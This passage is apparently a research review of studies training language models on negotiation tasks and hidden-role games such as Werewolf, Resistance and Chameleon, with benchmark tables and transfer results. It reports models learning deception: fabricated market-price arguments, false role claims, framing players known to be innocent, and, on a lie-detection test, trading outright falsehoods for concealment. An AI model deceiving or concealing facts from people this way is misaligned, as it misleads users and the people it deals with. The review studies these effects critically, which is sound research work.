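Results from Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) are much less encouraging. The benchmark has an agent schedule a meeting or buy a product for a user, and measures how much of the available value the agent secures. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always completed the task, but when they were buying, almost all the value went to the seller. Telling GPT-5.4 explicitly to push for the user's interests raised its average score by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

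The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Hakimov and colleagues multiplied the share of games completed within the rules by the quality of the result, which in Deal or No Deal depended on how efficiently the copies divided the items. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from fewer format errors, and an accommodating model can do very well. Microsoft counted only what one side got, so an accommodating model scores badly.

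A model's bargaining results also depend on its counterpart. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 as a buyer captured 38% of the gains against a copy of itself, 43% against Gemini 3 Pro and 66% against Qwen3-Max, so no single number describes how well it bargains.

Newer models still pay suppliers more than they have to. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and haggle with suppliers. Accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.50 on its scale. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 worst at 0.60, and no model bargained prices down to the supplier's cost. Of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal.

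Hua and colleagues state that frontier models routinely give up contested positions after little resistance and may reveal private facts without being asked. That fits Microsoft's results, but their counts of these behaviours come from a small untrained model. Their scores for the large models are also much higher than Microsoft's. GPT-4.1 scored close to zero as a buyer in Microsoft's tests and 0.80 in Hua and colleagues' adapted version of the same task, although both scores measure the share of the bargaining range that the buyer captured. Microsoft used one seller and Hua and colleagues used three opponents, which may explain much of the difference.

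### The six tasks and their rewards

Hua and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, call their training recipe SocialRL. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, describes a separate method with the same name for role-played social situations. Its reward comes from a judging model that scores every message on six qualities, including progress towards the speaker's goal and care for the relationship. Hua and colleagues reward only the final outcome and use no judging model.

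They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for each of six tasks:

| Task | What the two sides settle | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | The value of each item |
| CaSiNo | Who gets which packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip | Which supplies matter most |
| Job interview | Salary, weekly holiday, position, workplace and company | The value of each term |
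| Craigslist | The price of an item from a real classified advertisement | The price each side hopes for |
| Calendar | The time of a meeting | The value of each free slot |
| Marketplace | The price of a product | The worst price each side would accept |

Fixed rules turn each outcome into a reward between 0 and 1. In the two price tasks, the buyer earns the share of the bargaining range that it saves, much like the buyer trained in April 2026. The range runs from the buyer's target to the listing price in Craigslist, and from the seller's lowest acceptable price to the buyer's highest in Marketplace. If the price falls outside the range, the reward is capped at 0 or 1.

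Calendar applies the same idea to the user's best and worst possible slots. In the meeting game, Ines would earn 1 for Thursday and 0 for Tuesday, even though Tuesday is worth 4 to her. Failing to agree also earns 0, the same as agreeing on the worst slot.

The other three tasks need a different scale, because a score of 6 may be excellent when both players want the same items and poor when they want different ones. Let z be the player's score as a fraction of the maximum, and m a benchmark for what the player could reasonably expect. The reward is

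r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)],

where σ is the same function as in DPO. This still gives 0 for nothing and 1 for everything, but it rises fastest around the benchmark.

In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, the benchmark is the player's highest score among divisions that are Pareto optimal and leave neither side preferring the other's share. In the earlier game between a person and a model, the model's best such division was the hats and the ball, worth 7 out of 10, so m is 0.7. Improving from 6 to 7 points adds 0.16 to the model's reward, while improving from 3 to 4 adds 0.08. For the job interview, the benchmark comes from the contract that maximizes the lower of the two sides' scores.

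### Imitation where the model never tries the right tactic

Hua and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second model, called the critic, to predict the final reward from the conversation so far, whereas GRPO compares several conversations. PPO makes a choice more likely if the outcome is better than the critic predicted. Hua and colleagues trained the critic alone for 30 steps before using it to train the negotiator.

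Four of the six tasks needed no imitation. In Craigslist, PPO alone failed because the untrained buyer opened below its own target price in only 3% of negotiations, and reinforcement learning cannot reward a tactic that the model hardly ever tries. For Craigslist and Marketplace, Hua and colleagues therefore first used supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations to introduce low opening offers, then used PPO to refine them.

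The table below compares the trained models' scores on held-out scenarios with those of larger models. The last column gives the share of the gap between the untrained model and GPT-5.5 that training closed.

| Task | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | Best of GPT-4.1, 5.1 and 5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap to GPT-5.5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 89% |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.559 | 33% |
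| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.746 | 62% |
| Job interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.590 | 104% |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.673 | 0.702 | 60% |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.985 | 82% |

Hua and colleagues report in their abstract that training closed 73–122% of the gap to the frontier on the negotiation games, but they don't say there which model sets the frontier. If it is the best of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on each task, the scores above imply that training closed 64% of the gap on Calendar and between 83% and 117% on the other five tasks. Those three models date from 2025. The small models score well below GPT-5.5, which is also no longer current, on CaSiNo, Craigslist and Calendar.

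The percentage for CaSiNo is unreliable because the untrained model's score was only 0.023 below that of the best of the three older models and varied by about 0.014 between repeated tests.

Hua and colleagues don't identify the opponents used in training or testing. Their results show transfer to new scenarios, but without that information they can't show whether the trained models would do as well with an unfamiliar opponent. The buyer trained in April 2026 lost almost half its reward when its seller changed.

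### Lower openings and firmer language

The trained models concede more selectively. In one Craigslist negotiation, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer offered $150, then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190, for a reward of 1.

After training, 78% of Craigslist buyers' opening offers were below their target price, up from 3% before. On average, the trained buyer opened below its target by 1.48 times the gap between the target and the listing price, which would be an offer of about $111 with the prices in the example.

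Many of the untrained model's losses came from giving information away. It mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its Craigslist messages, and imitation alone reduced this to 1.0%. In Marketplace, 62% of its opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay, and this almost disappeared after PPO.

PPO also taught the Craigslist buyer to use phrases such as "final offer", which appeared in 13.3% of its messages. In a separate count by the researchers, firm language rose from 3% to 23% of messages in Craigslist and from 2% to 43% in the job interview, but stayed at 2% in Deal or No Deal. There, the model mainly learned to keep its valuable items after a rejection, and its messages became more polite.

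Some of the new arguments were made up. Imitation raised the share of Craigslist messages that referred to market prices from 3.7% to 29.6%, although the task supplies no such prices. Hua and colleagues treat these made-up references as a flaw. Haggling over price seems to encourage fabrication in models without this training too. Zhu and colleagues found that the lie rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6.4% in negotiations over several terms and 46.8% in haggling over price. Models that lied more than their counterparts also took a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated.

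The Calendar model became better at getting a good slot, but it also scheduled fewer meetings. Hua and colleagues compared it with the Marketplace model, which they used as a stand-in for a model without Calendar training:

| | Before Calendar training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled a meeting | 92% | 74% |
| Got the user's best slot | 16% | 38% |
| Reward of zero | 63% | 35% |

Failing to schedule a meeting also earns zero, so the share of conversations that ended in the user's worst slot must have fallen from about 55% to 9%. But roughly a quarter of requests now led to no meeting. Both outcomes earn the same reward, although a user who needs the meeting would prefer an inconvenient time to none.

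### The full transfer table

Hua and colleagues next tested each trained model on all six tasks. Each row below shows a model trained on one task, with its score on that task in bold. The last column shows how much its score on the other five tasks differs, on average, from the untrained model's.

| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job interview | Calendar | Marketplace | Average change elsewhere |
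|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 | |
| Deal or No Deal | **0.656** | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 | +0.005 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | **0.503** | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 | +0.003 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | **0.583** | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 | +0.050 |
| Job interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | **0.594** | 0.373 | 0.161 | +0.026 |
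| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | **0.540** | 0.172 | −0.060 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | **0.838** | +0.001 |

Transfer is far stronger between Craigslist and Marketplace than between any other pair of tasks. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and Marketplace training raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. The two tasks are closely related, since both involve haggling over a single price. The Marketplace gain is the only reason the Craigslist model has the best average. On the other four tasks, it scored an average of 0.017 lower than the untrained model.

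Much of this transfer seems to come from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. When Hua and colleagues later merged the models, they began with a copy that had only imitated Craigslist negotiations, and it already scored 0.444 on Marketplace. If the Craigslist model started from the same copy, imitation accounts for 0.270 of its 0.317 gain on Marketplace (85%), but only 30% of its gain on Craigslist. The tactic of opening low carried over to Marketplace, while most of what PPO added was useful only on Craigslist.

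Training on the job interview task helps most widely. It raised the scores on Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo and Calendar by 0.027 to 0.072. It also raised the Craigslist score by 0.010, which is within the variation between repeated tests, and slightly lowered the Marketplace score. A plausible explanation, which Hua and colleagues did not test separately, is that a negotiator with five terms to settle has to work out which ones to trade away, and that skill is also useful in dividing items.

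Calendar training cut the Craigslist score by 0.151 and the job interview score by 0.168, so the abstract's statement that structurally isolated games "transfer nothing" is too mild. Marketplace training also cut the job interview score, by 0.108. Of the 30 scores on tasks that a model had not trained on, only these three fell by more than 0.05, and only four rose by more than that.

### Did similar structure predict the transfer?

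Hua and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the games' structure. They describe Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo as "multi-issue allocation", Craigslist and Marketplace as "single-issue price", the job interview as "multi-issue contract", and Calendar as "slot coordination". These labels follow from the rules of the games, so anyone could have assigned them before seeing a result. But the paper gives no numerical measure of similarity, and it presents the claim about structure alongside the results, without recording a prediction made in advance.

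The labels predict the strong link between the two price tasks but do less well with the two allocation tasks, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. Training on one of these raised the score on the other by about 0.015, no more than scores vary between tests. Deal or No Deal scores improved more from calendar training than from CaSiNo training, and CaSiNo scores improved slightly more from Craigslist training than from Deal or No Deal training.

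The job interview clearly helped three other tasks and Calendar harmed two, although each is the only task of its kind and, going by their labels, both should be isolated. Describing the job interview as a "broad donor" and Calendar as "isolated" summarizes the results and could not have predicted them.

A fairer reading is that a specific tactic transfers when it helps in both games. Opening with a low offer, for example, helps in any haggling over price. Testing this idea would require new tasks and predictions written down before training.

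### Merging six specialists into one model

A useful assistant would need all six skills in one model. Hua and colleagues' main method was to train a single model on the tasks in turn, starting from the copy trained to imitate Craigslist negotiations. They used the transfer table to choose the order. They put Calendar first so that later training could repair the damage it caused, kept Craigslist and Marketplace together, and put the job interview last because training on other tasks tended to weaken that skill.

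They also tried a random order and a deliberately bad one. The table gives the average over all six tasks, then separates Calendar from the other five.

| Model | All six | Calendar | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged 4B, chosen order | 0.627 | 0.742 | 0.604 |
| Merged 4B, random order | 0.584 | 0.541 | 0.593 |
| Merged 4B, bad order | 0.562 | 0.641 | 0.546 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.625 | 0.673 | 0.615 |
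| GPT-5.1 | 0.619 | 0.573 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.613 | 0.643 | 0.607 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The merged model narrowly beat the three older GPT models overall, but only because of Calendar. On the other five tasks, it was slightly behind all three. Calendar also accounts for most of its lead over the random order. The benefit of using the transfer table is uncertain because there was only one run for each order and only ten scenarios per task in the final tests.

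The Calendar score improved as expected from the table, since CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal had both improved it in the separate tests. In checks during training, the score was 0.621 after the Calendar stage, then rose to 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal or No Deal, with no further Calendar practice. The merged model's final score was far above the 0.540 of the model trained only on Calendar.

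Training on six tasks in turn is slow, so Hua and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns from specialist models already trained on one task each. The student plays a task, and training then moves the probabilities it gave to each possible next word towards those the task's specialist would have given. The program more often chooses the tasks on which the student has the most left to learn.

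After 60 steps, the student averaged 0.597. To measure its progress on a task, the researchers divided its improvement by the specialist's lead over the starting model. In Marketplace, this was (0.771 − 0.444) / (0.838 − 0.444) = 83%. The average was 92.6%, but this excludes CaSiNo, where the student got slightly worse, and scores above 100% on two tasks offset shortfalls on the others. Capping each task at 100% gives 84.5%.

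### Learning to predict the other side's reply

In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues trained the 4B model so that, before sending a message, it writes down what the counterpart seems to want, chooses its own move, and predicts the reaction. A buyer might note that the seller wants a quick sale, offer $165, and predict a counter-offer rather than a refusal.

GPT-5.2 supplied example negotiations with these notes, and the small model learned by imitation only. The comparison model imitated the moves without the notes.

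| | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job interview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.476 | 0.454 |
| Untrained, instructed to write notes | 0.575 | 0.391 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.353 |
| Imitated moves only | 0.580 | 0.492 | 0.445 | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| Imitated notes and moves | 0.596 | 0.512 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.655 | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.626 | 0.567 |

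Telling the untrained model to write the notes made it worse on every task. Training it to write them helped on every task, though more than half of the advantage over imitating moves alone came from Craigslist. The gain may not be entirely due to thinking about the counterpart, because the notes also give the model more text to learn from and more computation before it acts. Hua and colleagues did not test notes of the same length about something else.

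They also compared the two kinds of note. The untrained model already identified the counterpart's preferences correctly 62% of the time, and training raised this only to between 63% and 71%. It predicted the counterpart's next action correctly about 54% of the time, and training raised this by roughly 30 percentage points. Among the trained models, those that predicted the next action better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences made little difference.

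This agrees with Cosentino and colleagues' car sale negotiations, in which sellers who knew the buyer's priorities got worse deals. But it is only a correlation. Accuracy about preferences changed too little to explain much of the difference in results, and a firm, consistent negotiator may simply face more predictable replies.

GameTalk's prediction bonus halved the model's wins, which seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' result, but the bonus rewarded even useless forecasts. Hua and colleagues' model learned to predict the reaction to a move it was about to make, using examples in which a stronger negotiator had also chosen the move.

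## Hidden-role games: persuasion, deduction and deception

In a hidden-role game, unlike in the negotiations described so far, the teams are secret, and players have to work out from the conversation who their allies are. The best-known example is Werewolf, also called Mafia.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on a six-player version of Werewolf. Two werewolves, who know each other's roles, play against a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers, who know only their own. Each night the werewolves kill someone and the Seer learns which side one player is on. The Witch has two potions for the whole game, one to save a victim and one to poison a player. Each day the survivors speak in turn and then vote to execute someone. The villagers win when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves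 win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

Suppose the werewolves kill a villager on the first night and the Seer learns that Donald is a werewolf. Three villagers and two werewolves remain, so if the villagers execute one of their own, the numbers are equal and the werewolves win. The Seer can accuse Donald, but Donald can claim to be the real Seer and accuse someone else. The other two villagers have little evidence except what Donald and the Seer say.

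The rules of a hidden-role game determine who won, however open the conversation is, so the result is a verifiable reward for persuasion and deduction. But each team gets only one reward for the whole game, so a villager who defended a werewolf all day gets full credit if the others vote correctly anyway.

The game is zero-sum between the teams, but the guarantee for self-play in two-player zero-sum games does not apply. The villagers share a payoff but not their private information, so they cannot act as one player.

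### Six games and two kinds of skill

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, collected 22 social games whose rules decide the outcome. Six of them have hidden roles:

| Game | Majority side | Hidden side | How the hidden side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Four villagers | Two werewolves | It equals the villagers in number |
| Undercover | Four players with the same secret word | Two players with a related word | One of them survives the votes until one opponent is left |
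| Insider | Four players who guess a word by asking questions | One player who knows the word | The group guesses the word but accuses the wrong player |
| Spyfall | Three players who know a location | One spy who doesn't | The spy survives until one opponent is left |
| Resistance | Three loyal players who send teams on missions | Two spies who can secretly sabotage them | Three missions fail |
| Chameleon | Four players who know which of 16 words is secret | One player who doesn't | The group accuses someone else, or the Chameleon guesses the word |

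A tournament among ten models rated each on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The two sides of a game required different skills. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini was the highest-rated loyal player (1296) but only a middling spy (1076). The small Qwen2.5-3B was also a middling spy (1050) but the worst loyal player (603).

Small models were especially bad at finding their opponents. In Werewolves, Qwen3-1.7B cast only 16% of its daytime votes for a werewolf, whereas random voting would have given 43%. Larger models deduced well but revealed too much. In one game of Chameleon, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at "rugby" with clues such as "scrum" and "ruck". One then said during the discussion that all the clues pointed to rugby, which gave the Chameleon the answer.

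Written advice helped only sometimes. When GPT-5-mini used a strategy guide it had written after playing against itself, its werewolves won 67% of games instead of 37%, but similar guides made little difference in Spyfall or Resistance. A Resistance guide it wrote from the rules alone told spies to sabotage every mission they were both on. This exposed both spies, and they won 2% of games.

### Earlier ways to reward good talk

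Researchers who trained models on these games before 2026 mostly added something to the win-or-lose reward. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a game based on the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote.

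Between messages, the program polls every living crewmate on whom they would vote for. To teach listening, it trains each crewmate to give the true imposter a higher probability. It also teaches speaking by rewarding each message with the change in the sum of these probabilities across the crewmates. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, the speaker earns 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6.

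Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained on the game's own rewards. Most of the gain came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games against imposters trained specifically to beat them.

The speaking reward depends on what the listeners come to believe, so a false message can earn it. The crewmates learned to invent evidence against the right person. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) carries a similar risk because it rewards a message for making the replies the speaker wants from the next player more likely and unwanted replies less likely, as estimated by a frozen model.

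In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a solver instead. They had Llama 3 8B play Werewolf against itself and propose several different speeches at each turn. They grouped these speeches by meaning into clusters such as "claims to be the Seer" or "defends a teammate". Each cluster became one move in a simplified game, which they solved with counterfactual regret minimisation. They then used DPO to train Llama towards speeches from the better clusters, and repeated the process with the improved model.

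This avoids the fixed list of tones that limited Gemp and colleagues' solver, because new clusters appear as the model learns to say new things. In the first round, one of the werewolves' clusters consisted of statements in which they accidentally admitted to being werewolves. By the later rounds, that cluster had disappeared, and a new one contained false claims to be the Seer, with invented findings.

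Over three rounds, the agent's win rate against its own final version rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the villagers. The best of four rival agents won 69% and 25% of its games against the same opponent. With 100 games per comparison, the final agent's leads of four and two percentage points are well within chance.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, objected to the win-or-lose reward because a team can win despite a bad move. They labelled individual moves as good or bad, using rules of thumb, the other players' votes and a checking model. They also argued that self-play produces rigid strategies, so they trained their model with a varied pool of other models. The model won 12 of 20 games of Werewolf against teams of experienced human players. Such evidence from games with people is rare, but the method also needed 331 games in which experts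 had explained their decisions.

### Learning from wins and losses alone

He, Li and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from game results alone. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon.

The model first imitated the winning side's turns in 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. This taught it the required format and some restraint. It then trained with GRPO, playing a single seat with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as its teammates and Gemma-3-27B as the other team.

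For each update, the program set up 36 games and played each one eight times with the same roles and seating. The learner's reward depended on whether it won or lost, with penalties for actions that the program couldn't read and for straying from the imitation-trained model. The main run lasted 180 updates, or about 52,000 games.

In the tests, the trained model controlled every player on its team. The table shows the win rate against Gemma-3-27B, with 360 games in each column, and the Elo rating over 17 SocialGym games against nine other models.

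| Model | Trained games | Held-out games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33% | 39% | 953 |
| With a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% | 1007 |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% | 1017 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% | 1060 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 58% | 1066 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 56% | 1122 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning contributed about equally to the improvement on the trained games. On the held-out games, imitation made no significant difference, and all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

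The 54% is a best case, because He and colleagues chose when to stop the main run based on its results on the held-out games. A repeat run did just as well on the trained games (81%), but its held-out score peaked at 51% after 60 updates and fell to 38% by update 180, slightly below where it started.

They also trained ten models with a lighter version of the recipe, which played half as many games per update, and tested them all after 240 updates. These models averaged 75% on the trained games and 46% on the held-out ones, where they ranged from 41% to 51%. All ten scored above the imitation-trained model's 40% on the held-out games, so some skill does seem to transfer to new games, but the typical gain is closer to 6 percentage points than 15. The main recipe produced gains of 4 and 7 points for two other sizes of Qwen3, which is consistent with this.

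Reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's rating in the 17-game ranking by 42 points, roughly the difference between winning 50% and 56% of the time. Most of the gain came from the hidden-role games, three of which the model had trained on. The 1.7B and 32B models also improved at bargaining. No model changed significantly in normal-form games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, or in social-strategy games, where players form alliances but have no secret roles. If training had taught the models to deceive in general, they should have improved at the bluffing games.

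### One seat, one team or both teams

He and colleagues also tried letting the learner play every member of its team, or both teams in self-play. All three arrangements reached about 68% on the trained games within the first 60 updates, after which their results diverged.

| Learner controls | Trained games | Held-out games | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat | 81% | 54% | Stable |
| Its whole team | 80% | 47% | Stable |
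| Both teams | 69% | 43% | Collapsed near update 90 |

When self-play collapsed, the model's messages ran on until they hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help.

He and colleagues did not test why training only one seat worked best, but a likely reason is that the learner's teammates were frozen. The learner gains from a message only if these unchanged teammates can understand and act on it, whereas copies that learn together can settle on habits that only they share.

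Sarkar and colleagues had seen an extreme case. When all their crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent in the discussion and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the imposter. This won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but it would fail against an imposter who knew about it. Freezing one crewmate solved the problem. The opposing team also keeps changing in self-play, so IB-RL needed older opponents and a slowly changing customer to train both sides safely.

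All twelve single-seat runs finished without collapsing, which is good evidence that the method is stable. The evidence that it transfers better is much weaker. The repeat of the single-seat run scored 38% on the held-out games at update 180, and the ten lighter runs averaged 42% at update 120. Both are below the 47% that whole-team training achieved, apparently in a single run, so the single-seat lead could be due to one lucky run.

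### Sixty updates too many

He and colleagues continued the main run from 180 to 240 updates. The model's win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the trained games but fell from 54% to 45% on the held-out games, a decline that results from the trained games alone would not have shown.

Two hidden roles account for the whole net loss across the held-out games. The Resistance spies went from 52 wins in 60 games to 27, and the Chameleon went from 58 to 40. These two roles won 43 fewer games, but the net fall was 35, so the other roles together won 8 more.

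The mistakes were elementary. A spy on a mission can make it fail by secretly playing a "fail" card. Spies did this 98% of the time at update 180 but only 60% at update 240. Caught chameleons could still win by naming the secret word, but their success rate fell from 92% to 37%. One correctly guessed "rabbit" at update 180. At update 240, in the same game, it said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed "moo", its own clue.

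Some of the earlier gain in these games was just as basic. The imitation-trained spies had played the fail card only 64% of the time, compared with 82% for the untrained model. A spy that learns to sabotage missions consistently will win more often without being any more persuasive.

The ten lighter runs showed no such decline after 240 updates, but they had played only as many games as the main run had by update 120. The repeated run began to lose its held-out skill after 60 updates. No fixed number of updates is therefore safe. A developer would need a separate set of games to decide when to stop training, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have one.

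### Coordination carried over and concealment did not

The results also differ between the two sides. The next table covers all six games and adds Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent that the learner never played against in training.

| Share of games won | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side against Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 61% | 66% |
| Majority side against Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 57% | 54% |
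| Hidden side against Gemma-3-27B | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% | 36% |

At update 180, the majority side had gained about 16 points against either opponent. The hidden side had gained 22 points against its training opponent but none against the new one.

The majority side mainly learned to share information and vote together. In Werewolves, Seers announced what they had found in 63% of their speeches, compared with 35% after imitation. The villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. In 37 of 60 games they all voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. The share of votes for a hidden player also rose in the held-out games, from 47% to 64%.

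The players often coordinated by repeating each other's statements. In one game, the Seer said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and proposed voting to execute them. The other villagers repeated the speech word for word, including Shirley, who therefore referred to herself by name. The villagers executed a werewolf and later won the game.

Repeating a teammate works well when every villager is the same model, as it was in all these tests. He and colleagues varied the opponent but never the teammates, so they haven't shown that the villagers could coordinate with a different model or a person. A werewolf who claims to be the Seer first could also easily mislead villagers who repeat whatever a self-declared Seer tells them.

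The hidden players also copied others to blend in. In one game of Chameleon, the Chameleon repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then repeated that group's accusation against a player whose clue had been "south". All five players voted for the accused player, who was innocent. Such copying evidently fooled Gemma more than it fooled Qwen3.8. Only the majority side's gains carried over, perhaps because an honest player's information is useful against any opponent, while a disguise has to suit the players it is meant to fool.

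### Fewer false claims and more framing

He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the speeches with every player's secret role in view and label the deception in them. The hidden side changed its methods during training:

| Share of hidden players' speeches | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States something it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
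| Accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |

A werewolf takes less risk by calling somebody's behaviour suspicious than by claiming a false Seer result, because the real Seer can refute the false result but nothing in the game's record contradicts the suspicion. The reward did not depend on honesty, so it favoured whichever deception was harder to refute.

The fall in false statements also depends on excluding Undercover, a game in which hidden players pass as members of the majority by describing its word as if it were their own. They did so in half of their speeches at update 180.

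To see whether any of this affected behaviour outside the games, He and colleagues used the *AI-LieDar* test (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which gives a model a goal that conflicts with telling the truth. In one scenario, the model represents a health department and must win support for a flu vaccine that it has been told is ineffective and sometimes dangerous. A second model, playing a member of the public, asks whether the vaccine works and is safe. A judging model then classifies the conversation as truthful, a partial lie (concealing facts or answering vaguely) or falsification.

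| Share of conversations | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| Partial lie | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Falsification | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |

Imitation training made the model somewhat more honest. When asked about a faulty product, the untrained model replied that it could "confidently say there are no known issues", while the imitation-trained model mentioned a problem with the zipper. Reinforcement learning further reduced outright falsehoods, but the model concealed the truth instead, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

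This looks like the model's habit from the games of avoiding claims that somebody could check. It could also be a result of the model saying less, which gives it fewer chances to lie and more chances to leave things out. The imitation-trained model's replies were only about half as long as the untrained model's, and after reinforcement learning the model sometimes did nothing on its turn.

Models can deceive in games without being trained on them. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game designed to draw out deception, every frontier model tested deceived, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. Models also deceive in games without hidden roles. GameTalk's pricing model, for example, learned to promise high prices and then undercut its opponent. Training on game outcomes seems to influence which kind of deception a model uses most more than whether it deceives.

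### When the result teaches too little

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion about the same kind of reward in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, published a month before He and colleagues' paper. They trained a model in one seat at a time, in six hidden-role games, and gave it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if not. The other players were fixed models without special training.

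The model did best in Secret Hitler, where it finished with a reward of about 0.63. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, its reward rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. In Werewolf, its reward peaked at 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. It made little lasting progress in the other three games.

The exception was the Assassin, an evil player in Avalon. If the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily on the win-or-lose reward alone, while models fixed in three other roles did not. The Assassin's result depends largely on one deduction, so the reward is a fairly clear signal of whether that deduction was right. The model also learned to say very little until its final guess.

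Zhang and colleagues therefore built a reward that gives credit for the steps towards winning. It has three main parts:

- reading, a score for how accurately the player identifies hidden roles
- influence, a score for how far other players' later votes follow the player's stated intention
- game events, such as voting out a werewolf

The program subtracts penalties for malformed replies and for illegally revealing secret information. It scores suspicions with F1, a measure that penalises both missed werewolves and false accusations. If the werewolves are Ann and Ben, a player who suspects Ben and Carl scores 0.5, and a player who suspects only Ben scores 0.67.

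An experiment that varied only the prompt suggests that trying to influence other players works better when combined with inferring their roles. Without further training, Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games as the good side in Werewolf. It won 30% when instructed to track hidden roles, only 12% when instructed to plan its influence on others, and 34% with both instructions. A player who becomes more persuasive without knowing who the werewolves are may persuade the group to vote out the wrong person.

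For the full games, Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together. The side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. The researchers then tested the trained good side in nine-player Werewolf against nine other models, playing 100 games against each. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. The wins clearly don't depend on a single opponent, but the size of the gain is unknown because the researchers don't report the untrained model's results against the same nine. As in He and colleagues' study, these results are evidence of transfer for the majority side only.

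Zhang and colleagues also collected ratings of complete games from evaluators who did not know which model had played. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average overall score rose from 1.43 to 2.52, and strategic correctness from 1.21 to 2.38. The trained players seemed only slightly more human, at 2.00 compared with 1.64. The paper presents this as a human evaluation, but its robustness check guards against overlap between the evaluator and one of the competing models, Qwen3.7-Plus. Some of the ratings therefore seem to have come from a language model.

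### Whether the two studies conflict

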